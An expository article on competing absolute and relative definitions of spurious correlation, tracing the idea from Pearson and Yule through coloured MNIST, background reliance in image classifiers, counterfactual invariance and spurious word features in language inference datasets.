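# Are Spurious Correlations Always Harmful? Relative and Absolute Definitions of Spuriousness

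## What makes a correlation spurious, and why the definition is disputed

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a statistical link between a property of an input and the correct output, where the link is in some sense the wrong one to use. The usual example is an image classifier that tells cows from camels by the ground they stand on. Nearly all researchers on the subject consider this classifier faulty, but they disagree about why. The fault may be that standing on grass does not make an animal a cow, or only that new photographs could show cows on a beach. The disagreement matters in practice because cues like grass often raise a model's accuracy on familiar data, and removing them loses some of that accuracy.

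### How a model comes to rely on a cue

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, such as an image, and returns a label y, such as "cow". A feature, or cue, is any property of the input that the model could use to predict the label, such as the animal's outline or the colour behind it. A core feature is a property of the thing the label names, like a cow's shape. Grass is not a core feature of cows, but it still predicts the label if most cows in the training data stand on grass. A shortcut is an easily learned feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a core feature.

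Developers seldom write f by hand. They collect n labelled examples and run an algorithm that adjusts the model until its average error on them is low:

(1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here ℓ, the loss, is a number that grows as the prediction gets further from the true label. The procedure is called empirical risk minimisation. The sum does not depend on *why* a feature predicts the label. If an attribute such as background is strongly correlated with the label and is easier to learn than the alternatives, the trained model will favour it (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*). The cows and camels are a thought experiment from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019). Most of the cow pictures show green pasture and most of the camel pictures show desert, so a network can reach a low training error by labelling green landscapes as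 cows and beige ones as camels. It then fails on an easy picture of a cow on sand.

The ordinary test would not reveal this. Developers shuffle their data, hold part of it back, and measure the model's accuracy on that part. This gives within-distribution accuracy, which is accuracy on new examples from the same distribution as the training data. If the held-back cows also stand on grass, the grass rule still labels them correctly. It fails only under a distribution shift, which is any difference between the training distribution and the deployment distribution (the inputs and labels encountered in use). Arjovsky and colleagues object to the shuffling itself, which they describe as "something that we do, not something that Nature does for us". Their example is MNIST, a popular dataset of handwritten digits. The handwriting came from different writers under different conditions, and the people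 who prepared the dataset mixed it so that the training and test portions would look alike. After this mixing, nobody can tell from the two portions which patterns held for every writer and which held only for some.

### Correlation without causation

Statisticians were using the word "spurious" long before anyone trained a neural network. Karl Pearson, one of the founders of modern statistics, applied it in 1897 to something rather narrow. Take measurements of three bones and group them in threes at random, so that no real relation exists between the members of a group. Now divide the first and second measurements by the third. The two ratios correlate, because an unusually large third bone shrinks both of them. Yule's textbook, *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, derives the approximate size of the effect:

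ρ = v₃² / √((v₁² + v₃²)(v₂² + v₃²))

where each v is the standard deviation of a measurement divided by its mean. When the three are equal, ρ is 0.5, a respectable correlation from pure noise. Pearson extended the word to mixtures of unlike groups. If neither of two groups shows any correlation within itself, pooling them can still produce one, and Pearson thought that it "may properly be called spurious", in a passage that Judea Pearl reproduces on a lecture slide, *Pearson's Shock*. In neither case has anyone made an arithmetical mistake. The correlation really is in the numbers, and what it lacks is an "organic" relation, Pearson's word, between the things measured.

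*Correlations Genuine and Spurious in Pearson and Yule* (Aldrich, 1995) credits both men with the main interpretations of correlation that statisticians used over the following century. G. Udny Yule's best-known contribution on spurious correlation concerns chance. *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?* (Yule, 1926) reports a correlation of 0.9512 between the share of English marriages that took place in the Church of England and the death rate, year by year from 1866 to 1911. With 46 observations and a true correlation of zero, the standard formula gives a standard error of about 0.147. Yule called the correlation "simply a fluke", even though it was nearly six and a half standard errors from zero, with odds of many millions to one against it.

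The formula fails because it assumes independent draws, whereas each series drifts slowly downwards for decades, so its successive values are not independent. To show how badly it fails, Yule took two sine curves a quarter-period apart. Their correlation over a full period is exactly zero. Over a short stretch, though, each curve is close to a straight line, and the correlation is close to +1 or −1. For short windows placed at random, the most common correlations are those furthest from the true value of zero. Only a much longer record would correct this, not more decimal places.

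Yule also anticipated that some enthusiast might attribute both declines to the progress of science, which would give the two series a common cause. He found this absurd, and most readers will agree, but rejecting it takes a judgement about causes, because the 46 pairs of numbers do not settle the matter.

The shared cause is the best-studied source of non-causal correlation. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave it a general form in 1956. If X and Y are statistically dependent, then some Z causally influences both (Z may be X or Y itself), and once Z is fixed the dependence disappears:

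P(X, Y | Z) = P(X | Z) · P(Y | Z)

Ice-cream sales and crime both rise in hot weather. If heat fully explains their correlation, the correlation disappears among days with the same temperature. But this test alone can't show that a correlation is spurious. Holding a third variable Z fixed would also remove the correlation between X and Y if X caused Z and Z caused Y, and X would then be a genuine cause of Y. Herbert Simon argued in 1954 that distinguishing spurious correlations from real ones requires a precise and usable definition of causality. Formal criteria grew out of this demand.

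Reichenbach's principle does not cover selection, where the correlation comes from how examples enter the dataset. Suppose that cows and camels turn up equally often on grass and on sand, and that a photographer keeps nine in ten of the typical scenes (cow on grass, camel on sand) but only one in ten of the others. Then 90% of the cows in the collection stand on grass, although animal and ground were independent before selection. Whether a picture is kept is a *common effect* of animal and ground, and looking only at the kept pictures makes the two correlated. Arjovsky and colleagues attribute the correlation in their cow and camel example to selection, though in real photographs farming presumably accounts for some of it.

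Chance, common causes and selection all produce non-causal correlations, but some of these last longer than others. A correlation produced by chance should fade as data accumulate. One produced by selection will last as long as people keep collecting data in the same way, and one produced by a common cause may last as long as the cause keeps acting. These differences matter a great deal to someone who only wants to predict, but hardly matter to someone who wants to intervene, for instance by banning ice cream to cut crime, because the intervention fails whatever the source of the correlation.

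### Absolute and relative definitions

The moon supplies a clean case. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, consider the tidal range, the difference between high and low water, and the peak brightness of the night. Both depend on the phase of the moon. Neither affects the other: a town that floods its seafront with electric light does not raise the sea. By the statistical definition, the correlation between them is spurious. It is also about as stable as anything in nature, and Bell and Wang remark that a model which predicted tides from night-time brightness might do reasonably well. (They use "correlation" for any observed relationship, which is just as well, since tides are large at new moon as well as at full moon. The darkest nights and the brightest both go with a large range, so the relationship is not a straight line.)

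Someone who calls moonlight a spurious cue for the tide is probably using an absolute definition. On that definition, the causal facts about a feature and a label settle whether the feature is spurious, regardless of where, by whom or by what model it is used. Someone who answers "not for this purpose" is using a relative definition, on which the question has no answer until something more is specified, such as the purpose.

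Relative definitions differ in what they make spuriousness depend on. Most often it is the deployment distribution. Moonlight, for example, is a useful cue on a dark coast but a poor one if the light meter is later installed under a street lamp. Spuriousness may also depend on the learner, since two models trained on the same data can rely on the same cue to very different degrees. Other definitions make it depend on the task, so grass is irrelevant when the task is to name the animal but relevant when it is to describe the scene. It may also depend on the views of a person or research community about which cues a model ought to use, which Bell and Wang sort into four "pragmatic frames". Moneda (2021) drew the contrast with absolute definitions early on, in a personal blog post titled *Spurious correlation, machine learning, and causality*. Once the verdict depends on a task, a model or a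 dataset, spuriousness is "a relative concept instead of an absolute definition of two variables".

A relative definition of spuriousness depends on the deployment distribution, but it is not arbitrary. Once that distribution is specified, whether moonlight predicts the tide there is a factual question. The main drawback is that someone has to specify the distribution, often before anybody knows where the model will be used. An absolute definition avoids this problem, and a team could in principle write one list of forbidden features and use it everywhere. But that list would include moonlight, even for deployments where moonlight predicts the tide.

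Published work does not separate the definitions of "spurious" very carefully. In their survey of the field, Ye and colleagues first define a spurious correlation in the statistical sense, as a relationship that is coincidental or confounded by an outside variable. In the abstract, however, they call these correlations spurious because they "tend to change with shifts in real-world data distributions". Their formal definition adds that a spurious attribute is "non-predictive" of the label. Read literally, this would rule out every shortcut, since a shortcut by definition predicts the label in the training data. Presumably they mean something closer to "not part of what the label names". These criteria agree in many textbook cases, where the imprecision does no harm, but they conflict for moonlight and tides, because that correlation is confounded yet also stable and predictive.

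### The coloured digits

Nobody knows exactly how often each cue agrees with the label in natural photographs. Arjovsky and colleagues built a dataset in which these rates are fixed in advance, which makes it convenient for testing different definitions. They give each greyscale MNIST digit a binary label: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9. They then flip this label at random for a quarter of the images, so a classifier that recognised every digit would still be right only 75% of the time. To choose the colour, they flip a copy of the resulting label with a probability that depends on the environment (one source or setting of data), then paint the digit red if the outcome is 1 and green if it is 0. The flip probability is 0.2 and 0.1 in the two training environments and 0.9 in the test environment.

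| Environment | Shape gives the right label | Colour agrees with the label |
|---|---|---|
| First training environment | 75% | 80% |
| Second training environment | 75% | 90% |
| Test environment | 75% | 10% |

Shape is the core feature here and colour is the shortcut, but colour predicts the label better in training. If the two training environments contribute equally, colour agrees with the label 85% of the time, while shape agrees 75% of the time. The chance that colour is right and shape is wrong is 0.85 × 0.25, or about 0.21; the chance of the reverse is 0.15 × 0.75, or about 0.11. When the two cues conflict, colour is therefore nearly twice as likely to be right, so the most accurate rule for new images from the same mixture is to use colour alone.

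A network that Arjovsky and colleagues trained by minimising average error came close to that rule. It met its training objective, scoring 87.4% in the training environments, but it scored 17.1% in the test environment, where guessing would score 50%. The training score is a little above the 85% that colour alone can achieve, probably because the network had memorised some of its training images. The test score is a little above the 10% that colour alone would achieve, so the network had made some use of shape.

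Oddly, the program in this construction computes the colour from the label, so the link between them exists because colour is an effect of the label, not because of chance, a common cause or selection. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) restates the agreement rates as 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 and adds versions of the dataset in which the link arises through confounding or selection. In the selection version, the probability of the label given the whole coloured image is the same in every environment, whereas in the other versions it changes. Colour can therefore predict the label through several different mechanisms, and a pooled training set gives a model little information about which one produced the link.

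If a feature counts as spurious unless it causes the label, colour in the original dataset is spurious in all three environments, including the one where it predicts the label correctly 90% of the time. If spuriousness is instead defined relative to a deployment distribution, the answer depends on the data the model will be used on. Switching from the colour rule to the shape rule lowers accuracy by ten percentage points on images from the training mixture, so a developer who expects only such images has no obvious reason to call colour spurious. For a developer who will deploy the model in the test environment, the same switch raises accuracy by 65 points.

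## How background cues improve accuracy on familiar data

Dropping any informative cue can lower accuracy on familiar data, as the switch from colour to shape did on the coloured digits. As long as new data come from the same distribution as the training data, extra information about an input, whether about the cow or the grass, cannot make the best possible guess worse. Estimates of how much real classifiers gain from backgrounds vary a good deal with how researchers remove the background.

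### Why an extra feature cannot hurt an ideal predictor

Call the label Y, the core feature S (for shape) and the extra cue C (for colour, or context). Imagine a predictor that has the exact probabilities for the data and always picks the most probable label. If it uses S alone, its error rate is

R(S) = 1 − E[max_y P(y | S)]

where E is the average over all inputs and the maximum runs over the possible labels. With both features the error rate is R(S, C) = 1 − E[max_y P(y | S, C)], and

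R(S, C) ≤ R(S)

A rule with access to both S and C can ignore C, so the best rule using both features is at least as accurate as the best rule using S alone. The same result follows from the formulas. For a fixed S, P(y | S) is the average of P(y | S, C) over the values of C, and the maximum of an average never exceeds the average of the maxima.

The two error rates are equal if C never changes the best guess, but C can still affect training. Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label, so the loss depends on the model's confidence as well as on whether its answer is correct. The lowest achievable average loss falls whenever C carries information about the label that S lacks. Training therefore favours using a weak cue even if it changes no decisions.

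This argument covers only one distribution. It also assumes that the predictor has the exact probabilities, but a real network has to estimate them from n examples, and each extra feature adds a possible source of error. With few examples, a background unrelated to the label will sometimes match it by chance, and the network may learn that match. An easy cue can also keep the network from learning the harder one properly.

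Discouraging the use of backgrounds can then raise accuracy even on ordinary images. *Learning Background Invariance Improves Generalization and Robustness in Self-Supervised Learning on ImageNet* reports gains of roughly 1 to 2% on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, from altering backgrounds during training. The gains reached 4.2% where labels were scarce, as one would expect if the problem is estimation. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) added about 11,000 manipulated images to the training set of an object detector (a model that locates objects as well as naming them), making the set about 9% larger. The detector's accuracy on unaltered photographs rose by 1.1 to 2.6%, depending on the manipulation. However, only one of the five manipulations replaced the background, while the others moved, turned or resized the object. These results don't contradict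 the inequality, which compares the best possible predictors.

### When colour beats shape

Let p be the probability that a coloured digit's colour agrees with its label. A rule that follows colour is right with probability p, so it is more accurate than the shape rule, which is right 75% of the time, when p exceeds 0.75.

| p | Follow colour | Follow shape | Best rule for that p |
|---|---|---|---|
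| 0.1 | 10% | 75% | 90% (take the opposite of the colour) |
| 0.6 | 60% | 75% | 75% (follow shape) |
| 0.75 | 75% | 75% | 75% (either) |
| 0.9 | 90% | 75% | 90% (follow colour) |

The last column is never below the shape column, as the inequality requires. In the first row, which is the test environment, p is 0.1 and colour is as informative as it is at 0.9, but a predictor built for that environment would match each colour to the opposite label. The failure comes from applying a rule learned at one value of p to data with another.

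Bayes' rule gives the probabilities behind the table. Since the colour depends only on the label, the two cues are independent given the label and their odds multiply. The two labels are about equally common, which makes the starting odds 1 to 1. At p = 0.9, if shape and colour both indicate label 1, the odds in favour of that label are

(0.75 / 0.25) × (0.9 / 0.1) = 3 × 9 = 27

so its probability is 27/28, or about 96%. If the cues conflict, the odds are 9 to 3 in favour of colour, which is then right 75% of the time. The cues agree on 70% of the images, and 0.70 × 27/28 + 0.30 × 0.75 comes to 0.90, exactly what colour achieves alone. Shape affects how confident the predictor should be but never changes its answer. If the developer moves this predictor unaltered to p = 0.1, it still gives its answer a probability of 96% whenever the cues agree, and it is right in only a quarter of those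 cases.

Two cues can be more accurate together than either is alone if their quality varies from image to image. Suppose half the digits are sharp and half are blurred. Shape predicts the label correctly for 95% of the sharp digits and 55% of the blurred ones, so its average is still 75%. Colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in both halves. The best rule uses shape for the sharp digits and colour for the blurred ones, and is right 87.5% of the time. Photographs are probably more like this, since some animals are in full view and others are blurred and partly hidden behind a fence.

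Networks can combine cues in much the same way. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (Setpal and Liu, 2026) points out that in a common type of image classifier, the score for each class is a sum of contributions from different positions in the image. Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so a sum is a natural way to pool evidence. But object and background positions enter the sum in the same way. Setpal and Liu fine-tuned such a network on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. It scored 98% on birds in their usual surroundings and 41% on the rest, below the 50% expected from guessing.

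### Recognition on matched and mismatched backgrounds

The most detailed recent measurements come from *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026). Bersch, Tran and Roig built a benchmark called ImageNet-OOC1k by recombining objects and backgrounds from ImageNet photographs, and tested 35 existing models on it without further training. They cut out 12,321 objects from 918 classes, using outlines drawn by other researchers. For the backgrounds, they removed the objects from 1,137 photographs and filled the holes with an inpainting program, which generates plausible scenery. A person supervised this step because automatic filling often left duplicated textures or parts of the object behind.

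For the main experiment, the researchers chose 260 backgrounds, ten from each of 26 kinds of scene, and pasted up to four objects of every class into each, producing 953,862 composites. The software was set to make each object about half as wide or as tall as the scene, place it at random, and slightly vary its brightness, colour and, in some cases, angle. None of these choices depended on whether the object suited the scene.

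Bersch and colleagues used the classifiers to measure how well an object suits a scene. The last layer of a classifier holds a list of weights for each class, and classes that look alike tend to have similar lists. The researchers compared these lists, averaging over ten classifiers, to get a distance between any two classes. For each background, they then ranked all the classes by their distance from the class of the object originally there. For a scene that once held a hen, other birds rank as close and most furniture as far.

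Accuracy was about 12 to 16 percentage points lower on images of the object alone, set against black, white or random noise, than on the original photographs. Six representative models shown only the background named the missing object 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. The background evidently narrows down the class even when it does not determine it, since about a quarter of the models' wrong answers were among the 25 classes nearest to the right one, compared with 2.9% when the researchers shuffled the labels.

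This kind of hint should help a model recognize objects that resemble the one originally in the scene and mislead it about objects that don't, and the composite images support this. In all 35 models, accuracy was lower for the most distant classes than for the nearest, by 9 to 19 points depending on the model. Bersch and colleagues could trace the conflict inside one model, a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a grid of patches). In some of its errors, many patches indicated the correct object but the final answer was still wrong. The correct class was among the top five answers in 98.7% of these cases.

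The decline is an average over 260 backgrounds. For 76 of them, accuracy instead tended to rise as the object became less like the one originally there, and for 25 of these the trend was strong. Natural scenes mostly showed the decline, while the exceptions were more often roads, rooms and other human settings. Bersch and colleagues hypothesize that a stretch of sea creates stronger expectations about its contents than a living room does.

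The result also depends on how distance is measured. Ranking the same composites by the distance between their classes in WordNet, a dictionary-like hierarchy of concepts, gave a U-shaped curve, with accuracy recovering for the most distant pairs. The steady decline is specific to distances that reflect how classifiers tell classes apart, so it isn't a general rule about odd-looking pictures.

### ImageNet-9 and the background gap

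*Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-9, a set of ImageNet photographs altered by cutting and pasting and sorted into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, fish and vehicle. Networks trained only on backgrounds classified ordinary images correctly about 40 to 50% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

Their main measure, the background gap, is the difference in accuracy between two kinds of composite image. One kind places the object on a background from another image of the same class, and the other uses a background from a randomly chosen class. Both are made by cutting and pasting, so the gap should mostly reflect the information in the background. It was 13 to 22 points for models trained on the nine classes and 6 to 14 points for models trained on all of ImageNet. Backgrounds chosen to mislead the model as much as possible had a far larger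 effect. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the model predict the background's class instead (88% in the abstract of the 2021 conference version, by Xiao and colleagues).

Xiao and colleagues also estimated how often correct classification depended on the background. For about 35% of the test images, the network classified the original correctly but failed when the object was placed on a random background.

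A network trained on objects with random backgrounds, which carried no information about the label, did much better on test images of the same kind than the network trained on ordinary images. It scored 71.53% against 53.58%, a gain of just under 18 points, although the paper's text reports 17.3. On ordinary photographs, however, it scored 73.23% against 85.95%. Its accuracy barely depended on the backgrounds, but this appears to have made it nearly 13 points less accurate on familiar data.

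As models improve, they can get better at using backgrounds and still depend on them less, because they also get better at recognizing objects. Sehwag, Oak and colleagues (2020), in *Time for a Background Check!*, tested 32 networks on ImageNet pictures with the object whited out. Among the seven they list individually, accuracy rose from 0.9% for the weakest to 5.9% for the strongest. The stronger networks also lost less accuracy when the researchers replaced the background and kept the object. Xiao and colleagues found both trends as well.

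### How much of the loss is lost context

These drops don't reliably show that a classifier without backgrounds would be 12 or 35 points worse, because cutting out an object also leaves rough edges, mismatched lighting and a kind of picture that was not in the network's training data. The 35% figure is an especially uncertain measure of the value of context, since it counts every image on which the composite fails for any reason.

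ResNet-50, a widely used network, was pre-trained on ImageNet and scored 96.2% on the original ImageNet-9 pictures, 82.3% when the objects were pasted onto backgrounds from the same class, and 76.3% when the backgrounds were random. About 14 of the 20 points lost with random backgrounds were also lost with same-class backgrounds, which still pointed to the right answer. Some of those 14 points may reflect lost context, since two pictures of dogs can have different settings, but damage from the pasting must account for a good part.

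Xiao and colleagues also trained a separate network on each version of the dataset and tested it on all the others. Part of the resulting grid is worth setting out, in percentages:

| Trained on | Ordinary images | Same-class backgrounds | Random backgrounds | Object on black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 85.95 | 73.80 | 53.58 | 63.23 |
| Same-class backgrounds | 75.01 | 74.40 | 51.36 | 61.65 |
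| Random backgrounds | 73.23 | 71.33 | 71.53 | 74.89 |
| Object on black | 54.62 | 47.63 | 35.88 | 84.20 |

The first row shows *reliance*, which is how much a model's predictions change when a feature is removed or altered. Switching from same-class to random backgrounds lowers that network's accuracy by about 20 points. Reliance differs from how much accuracy a network would lose if it had never had the cue. Comparing networks on the kind of image they were trained on comes closer to measuring that loss. The score is 74.40% with same-class backgrounds and 71.53% with random ones, so informative backgrounds add about three points here. A network trained on objects against black scored 84.20% on such pictures, less than two points below the ordinary network on ordinary pictures. That comparison probably overstates how much the object alone contributes, though, because a clean cut-out also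 reveals the object's exact location and outline.

The grid also shows that the network trained on same-class composites, whose backgrounds were informative, scored only 75.01% on ordinary photographs, nearly as low as the network trained on random backgrounds. About 11 of the 13 points lost with random backgrounds are therefore lost even without scrambling the classes, and scrambling adds only about two. A two-point difference between separately trained networks could partly be chance, and nine broad classes are an easy test. Still, a network can rely heavily on a cue that improves its accuracy only modestly.

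Bersch and colleagues had no same-class control for their difference of 12 to 16 points. Objects on black, white or noise are all unfamiliar to a network trained on photographs, so unfamiliarity may explain part of that difference. They checked the decline with distance more thoroughly, because the trend could have little to do with context if distant objects were smaller or harder to recognise. Adjusting for placement, size, and the average difficulty of each background and each cut-out reduced the average fall from 14.5 to 9.9 points, about two-thirds of its original size. A further check for visible seams around the object, on a separate sample, made almost no difference.

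Another way to avoid artefacts is to use unedited photographs. Zlotnikov and colleagues sorted 36,335 objects in such photographs by how strongly each kind of object is associated with its kind of scene. Their five detectors scored 23 to 35% lower on the least typical fifth than on the middle fifth, which fits the idea that context helps. That idea doesn't easily explain why they also scored 6 to 14% lower on the most typical fifth than on the middle fifth. Zlotnikov and colleagues suspect that detectors learn narrow contextual patterns and do badly when a scene only partly matches them. Another possible explanation is that typical scenes contain more small or overlapping objects, such as cutlery in a kitchen, which sorting photographs does not control for.

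Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, cropped each picture to a box around the object instead of cutting along its outline. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, cropping lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points for one classifier and by 5.0 points for another, which was trained on images paired with text. The box keeps some background and enlarges the object, so these drops may well understate the value of context. When the predictions from the cropped and full pictures disagreed, they chose between them using a weighted confidence score. This improved on the full picture alone for both models, by 1.0 and 0.3 points, although some of that gain comes from having two predictions. On photographs of fungi, where habitat is a clue to the species, cropping lowered accuracy by 2.6 points even after training on crops. Janouskova and colleagues object to the habit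 of calling such associations spurious and treating them as harmful, because this ignores what context contributes to recognition.

### Scene context in human vision

Xiao and colleagues note that human vision also uses the background as context and may need it when the object is blurred or distorted, much as the best rule for the half-blurred digits uses colour. *Human visual cortex and deep convolutional neural network care deeply about object background* describes an experiment that placed identical objects in different scenes and recorded viewers' electrical brain activity at the scalp. In the first tenth of a second, this activity reflected the background but not the object's category. The early layers of artificial networks showed the same pattern.

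A person may notice the beach immediately and still call the animal a cow, so processing a background early doesn't mean relying on it. Xiao and colleagues think their models rely on backgrounds more than people do, reasoning that most objects in ImageNet are clear enough for a person to recognise without the background.

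## Spurious as non-causal

The simplest absolute definition keeps the statisticians' meaning of the word: a feature is spurious for a label if it does not cause the label. On what Bell and Wang describe as a popular view of causation, one thing causes another if intervening on the first also changes the second. In symbols, a feature A causes a label Y if

P(Y | do(A = a))

differs between at least two values of a. The "do" means that someone sets A to the value a, instead of picking out the cases where it already has that value. Nothing in this formula refers to a model or a deployment distribution. Yet when Bell and Wang read 65 papers on spurious correlations, they found very few that relied on a formal causal definition. Image recognition suggests one reason.

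### Causes, effects and pixels

In a photograph of a cow, light reflected from the animal produced the pixels that show it. Repainting the grass in the image would not turn the animal into a camel, and neither would repainting the cow-shaped region. By the intervention test, neither the background nor the outline causes the animal to be a cow. Read literally, a definition meant to exclude the grass therefore makes every pixel feature spurious, including the core feature.

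Data of this kind are called anti-causal because the label causes the input. Medicine has many examples. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) describes a toy model of skin cancer with two causes and two symptoms. A predictor restricted to causes would have to ignore both symptoms, although patients usually go to the doctor because of their symptoms.

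One way out is to treat the label as the annotator's decision rather than a fact about the animal. The annotator looks at the picture and types "cow", so the pixels cause the label, and repainting the animal would change it. For text, Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, calls the direction of causation "somewhat vexed", because the writer may have had the label in mind or a reader may have assigned it afterwards. But under this reading, whether a feature is spurious depends on the annotator's habits. If the animal is blurred and the annotator guesses "cow" from the grass, the grass is a cause of the label and no longer counts as spurious.

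### Counterfactual invariance

A better repair drops the requirement that features cause the label and instead restricts how predictions may respond to a change. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, start with an attribute Z that should not influence the prediction. They write X(z) for the input that would have arisen if Z had been z and all else had stayed the same. Counterfactual invariance to Z then means that changing Z alone never changes the output of the predictor f:

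f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′,

apart from cases of probability zero. If Z is the ground, X(grass) and X(sand) are two photographs of the same animal in the same pose. A classifier that uses only the outline gives both the same label, while one that uses the ground may not. The formula therefore separates grass from outline even though neither causes the label.

The definition is absolute only after someone has chosen Z, and the formula would work just as well if Z were the animal's shape. Veitch and colleagues informally describe a spurious correlation as a model's dependence on something "an analyst thinks shouldn't matter", and they leave the choice to the analyst's judgement of the particular problem.

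An ordinary dataset also never contains both X(grass) and X(sand) for the same cow, so nobody can check the equation directly. Veitch and colleagues instead derived statistical patterns that any invariant predictor must show, and these depend on the causal direction of the data:

| Causal structure | Example | What invariance implies |
|---|---|---|
| The input causes the label, and a common cause links Z to the label | Predicting a review's "helpful" votes from its text, with sentiment as Z | Predictions are independent of Z |
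| The label causes the input | Predicting a film's star rating from a review, with genre as Z | Predictions are independent of Z among examples with the same label |

The difference matters for the coloured digits. They don't match either structure exactly, but their colour depends only on the label, which gives the independence pattern in the second row. In the pooled training data, colour agrees with the label 85% of the time. The shape rule therefore predicts label 1 for 0.85 × 0.75 + 0.15 × 0.25 = 67.5% of red digits and 32.5% of green ones. It fails the first condition even though it ignores colour, so a developer who enforced that condition would penalise the right rule. The shape rule satisfies the second condition, because among digits whose label is 1, it predicts 1 for 75% of both colours.

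Veitch and colleagues saw the same effect in Amazon reviews. During training, they added a penalty that pushed the model towards one of the two conditions. In one experiment, on anti-causal data (where the label causes the text), they altered the words "the" and "a" to carry an irrelevant signal. Reversing that signal changed 1.4% of the predicted labels with the matching penalty, compared with 2.8% for the best model trained with the mismatched penalty. In a second anti-causal experiment, on natural reviews, the mismatched penalty made the model more sensitive to the attribute it was meant to ignore. The matching penalty also improved accuracy when the association between sentiment and label changed, but somewhat lowered accuracy on familiar data.

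Invariance can make a predictor less accurate even when no association changes. Enthusiastic reviewers may write longer, more detailed reviews, which readers find more helpful. The detail is partly an effect of sentiment, so a predictor invariant to sentiment has to ignore it, even if detail makes reviews more helpful everywhere. Veitch and colleagues prove that the best invariant predictor also has the best worst-case performance if the association is "purely spurious", but it may not otherwise. "Purely spurious" means roughly that the parts of the text affected by Z add nothing about the label once Z is known.

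### Irrelevant cues and necessary cues

Some words that researchers call spurious do affect the label. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, separate them from irrelevant cues with two probabilities taken from the theory of causation. For a feature A with value a and a label y, with the rest of the text held fixed, these are

PN = P(Y(A ≠ a) ≠ y | A = a, Y = y)

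PS = P(Y(A = a) = y | A ≠ a, Y ≠ y)

where Y(A = a) is the label the text would have if A were set to a. The probability of necessity, PN, is the chance that replacing the feature would change the label. The probability of sufficiency, PS, is the chance that inserting it would produce the label. Joshi and colleagues then average both over the contexts in which the feature might occur.

Exclamation marks are neither necessary nor sufficient for a positive review, and a good model should ignore them. "The acting is superb" is positive with or without them, and adding them to "The acting is wooden" doesn't make it positive.

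Negation is different because an ideal reader must use both the negation word and the rest of the sentence. In natural language inference, a model decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (the "neutral" label). If the premise is "The museum opens on Sundays" and the hypothesis is "The museum does not open on Sundays", the label is contradiction. Deleting "not" changes the label to entailment, so the word is necessary. It is not sufficient, however, because the premise "The museum closes every weekend" entails the original hypothesis. A model that predicts contradiction whenever "not" appears will get this example wrong.

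Joshi and colleagues define the spuriousness of a feature as 1 − PS. This makes negation spurious even though it helps cause the label, which contradicts the definition at the start of this section. They admit that nearly every feature of language is spurious to some degree by this measure, since context can modify almost anything. The measure is also less absolute than it looks because it is an average, so "not" would score differently in a collection of texts with more double negatives.

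The distinction does predict how models respond to debiasing. Joshi and colleagues added "!!" to a quarter of the examples in MNLI, a standard inference dataset, so that 90% of the marked examples were neutral. They compared this cue with word overlap (the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise), which is a necessary cue for entailment. For each cue, they balanced the labels, trained a model only on examples with the cue or only on examples without it, and tested it on the other kind. The switch made little difference for "!!" but a large difference for overlap, because entailment between sentences with few words in common requires other knowledge, such as that northern Canada is cold. Erasing overlap from the model's internal representation also sharply lowered accuracy in the hardest group of examples, while erasing "!!" did not.

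Necessary cues are also hard to test. HANS is a set of test pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, whether or not the premise entails it. BERT-base correctly classified 12.9% of the HANS pairs without entailment, compared with 82.5% of the high-overlap pairs without entailment from MNLI itself. But the HANS pairs require understanding grammar that is rare in MNLI, such as the passive voice, so the low score reflects more than the model's reliance on overlap.

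### Competency problems

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take the strictest position. On a language-understanding task, they hold, *every* correlation between a single word and the label is spurious. They call a task a competency problem if

P(y | xᵢ) is the same for every label y,

for each single feature xᵢ. Even "amazing" should tell a model nothing about a review's sentiment, because "amazing" can occur under negation or in sarcasm, and a competent speaker would read the whole sentence.

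Real datasets break this rule, and Gardner and colleagues model this as the result of biased selection. Suppose someone draws reviews from a balanced source but discards each negative review containing "amazing" with probability r. The share of the remaining "amazing" reviews that are positive is then 1/(2 − r), which is two-thirds when r is one-half. Collecting more data in the same way makes the estimate of two-thirds more precise but does not remove the bias.

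Larger datasets contain more *detectable* artefacts. Gardner and colleagues tested about 28,000 words in SNLI, an older inference dataset with three labels, where an uninformative word would appear with each label a third of the time. Their correction for testing so many words requires a deviation of roughly five standard errors. A word with 100 occurrences must therefore appear with one label about 57% of the time to count as an artefact, but a word with 10,000 occurrences needs only about 36%. The words with the strongest evidence of an association with "neutral" were "for" and "to". Models had picked up such patterns. Given a single word, a model trained on SNLI put 8 to 15 percentage points more probability on the associated label for strongly correlated words than for weakly correlated ones. This is an odd test, though, since the model has nothing else to go on.

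Gardner and colleagues also concede that using the correlation with "amazing" is useful if the aim is to classify film reviews accurately. They consider it misleading only if the aim is a machine that understands how language expresses sentiment. Their definition, the strictest in the literature, is therefore relative to a goal.

Eisenstein's reply begins with the example "the pizza was amazing", in a dataset where both nouns and adjectives correlate with sentiment. Gardner and colleagues treat "pizza" and "amazing" alike, but it is easier to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza than reviewers who use "amazing" as an insult. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" also doesn't change the sentiment, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it.

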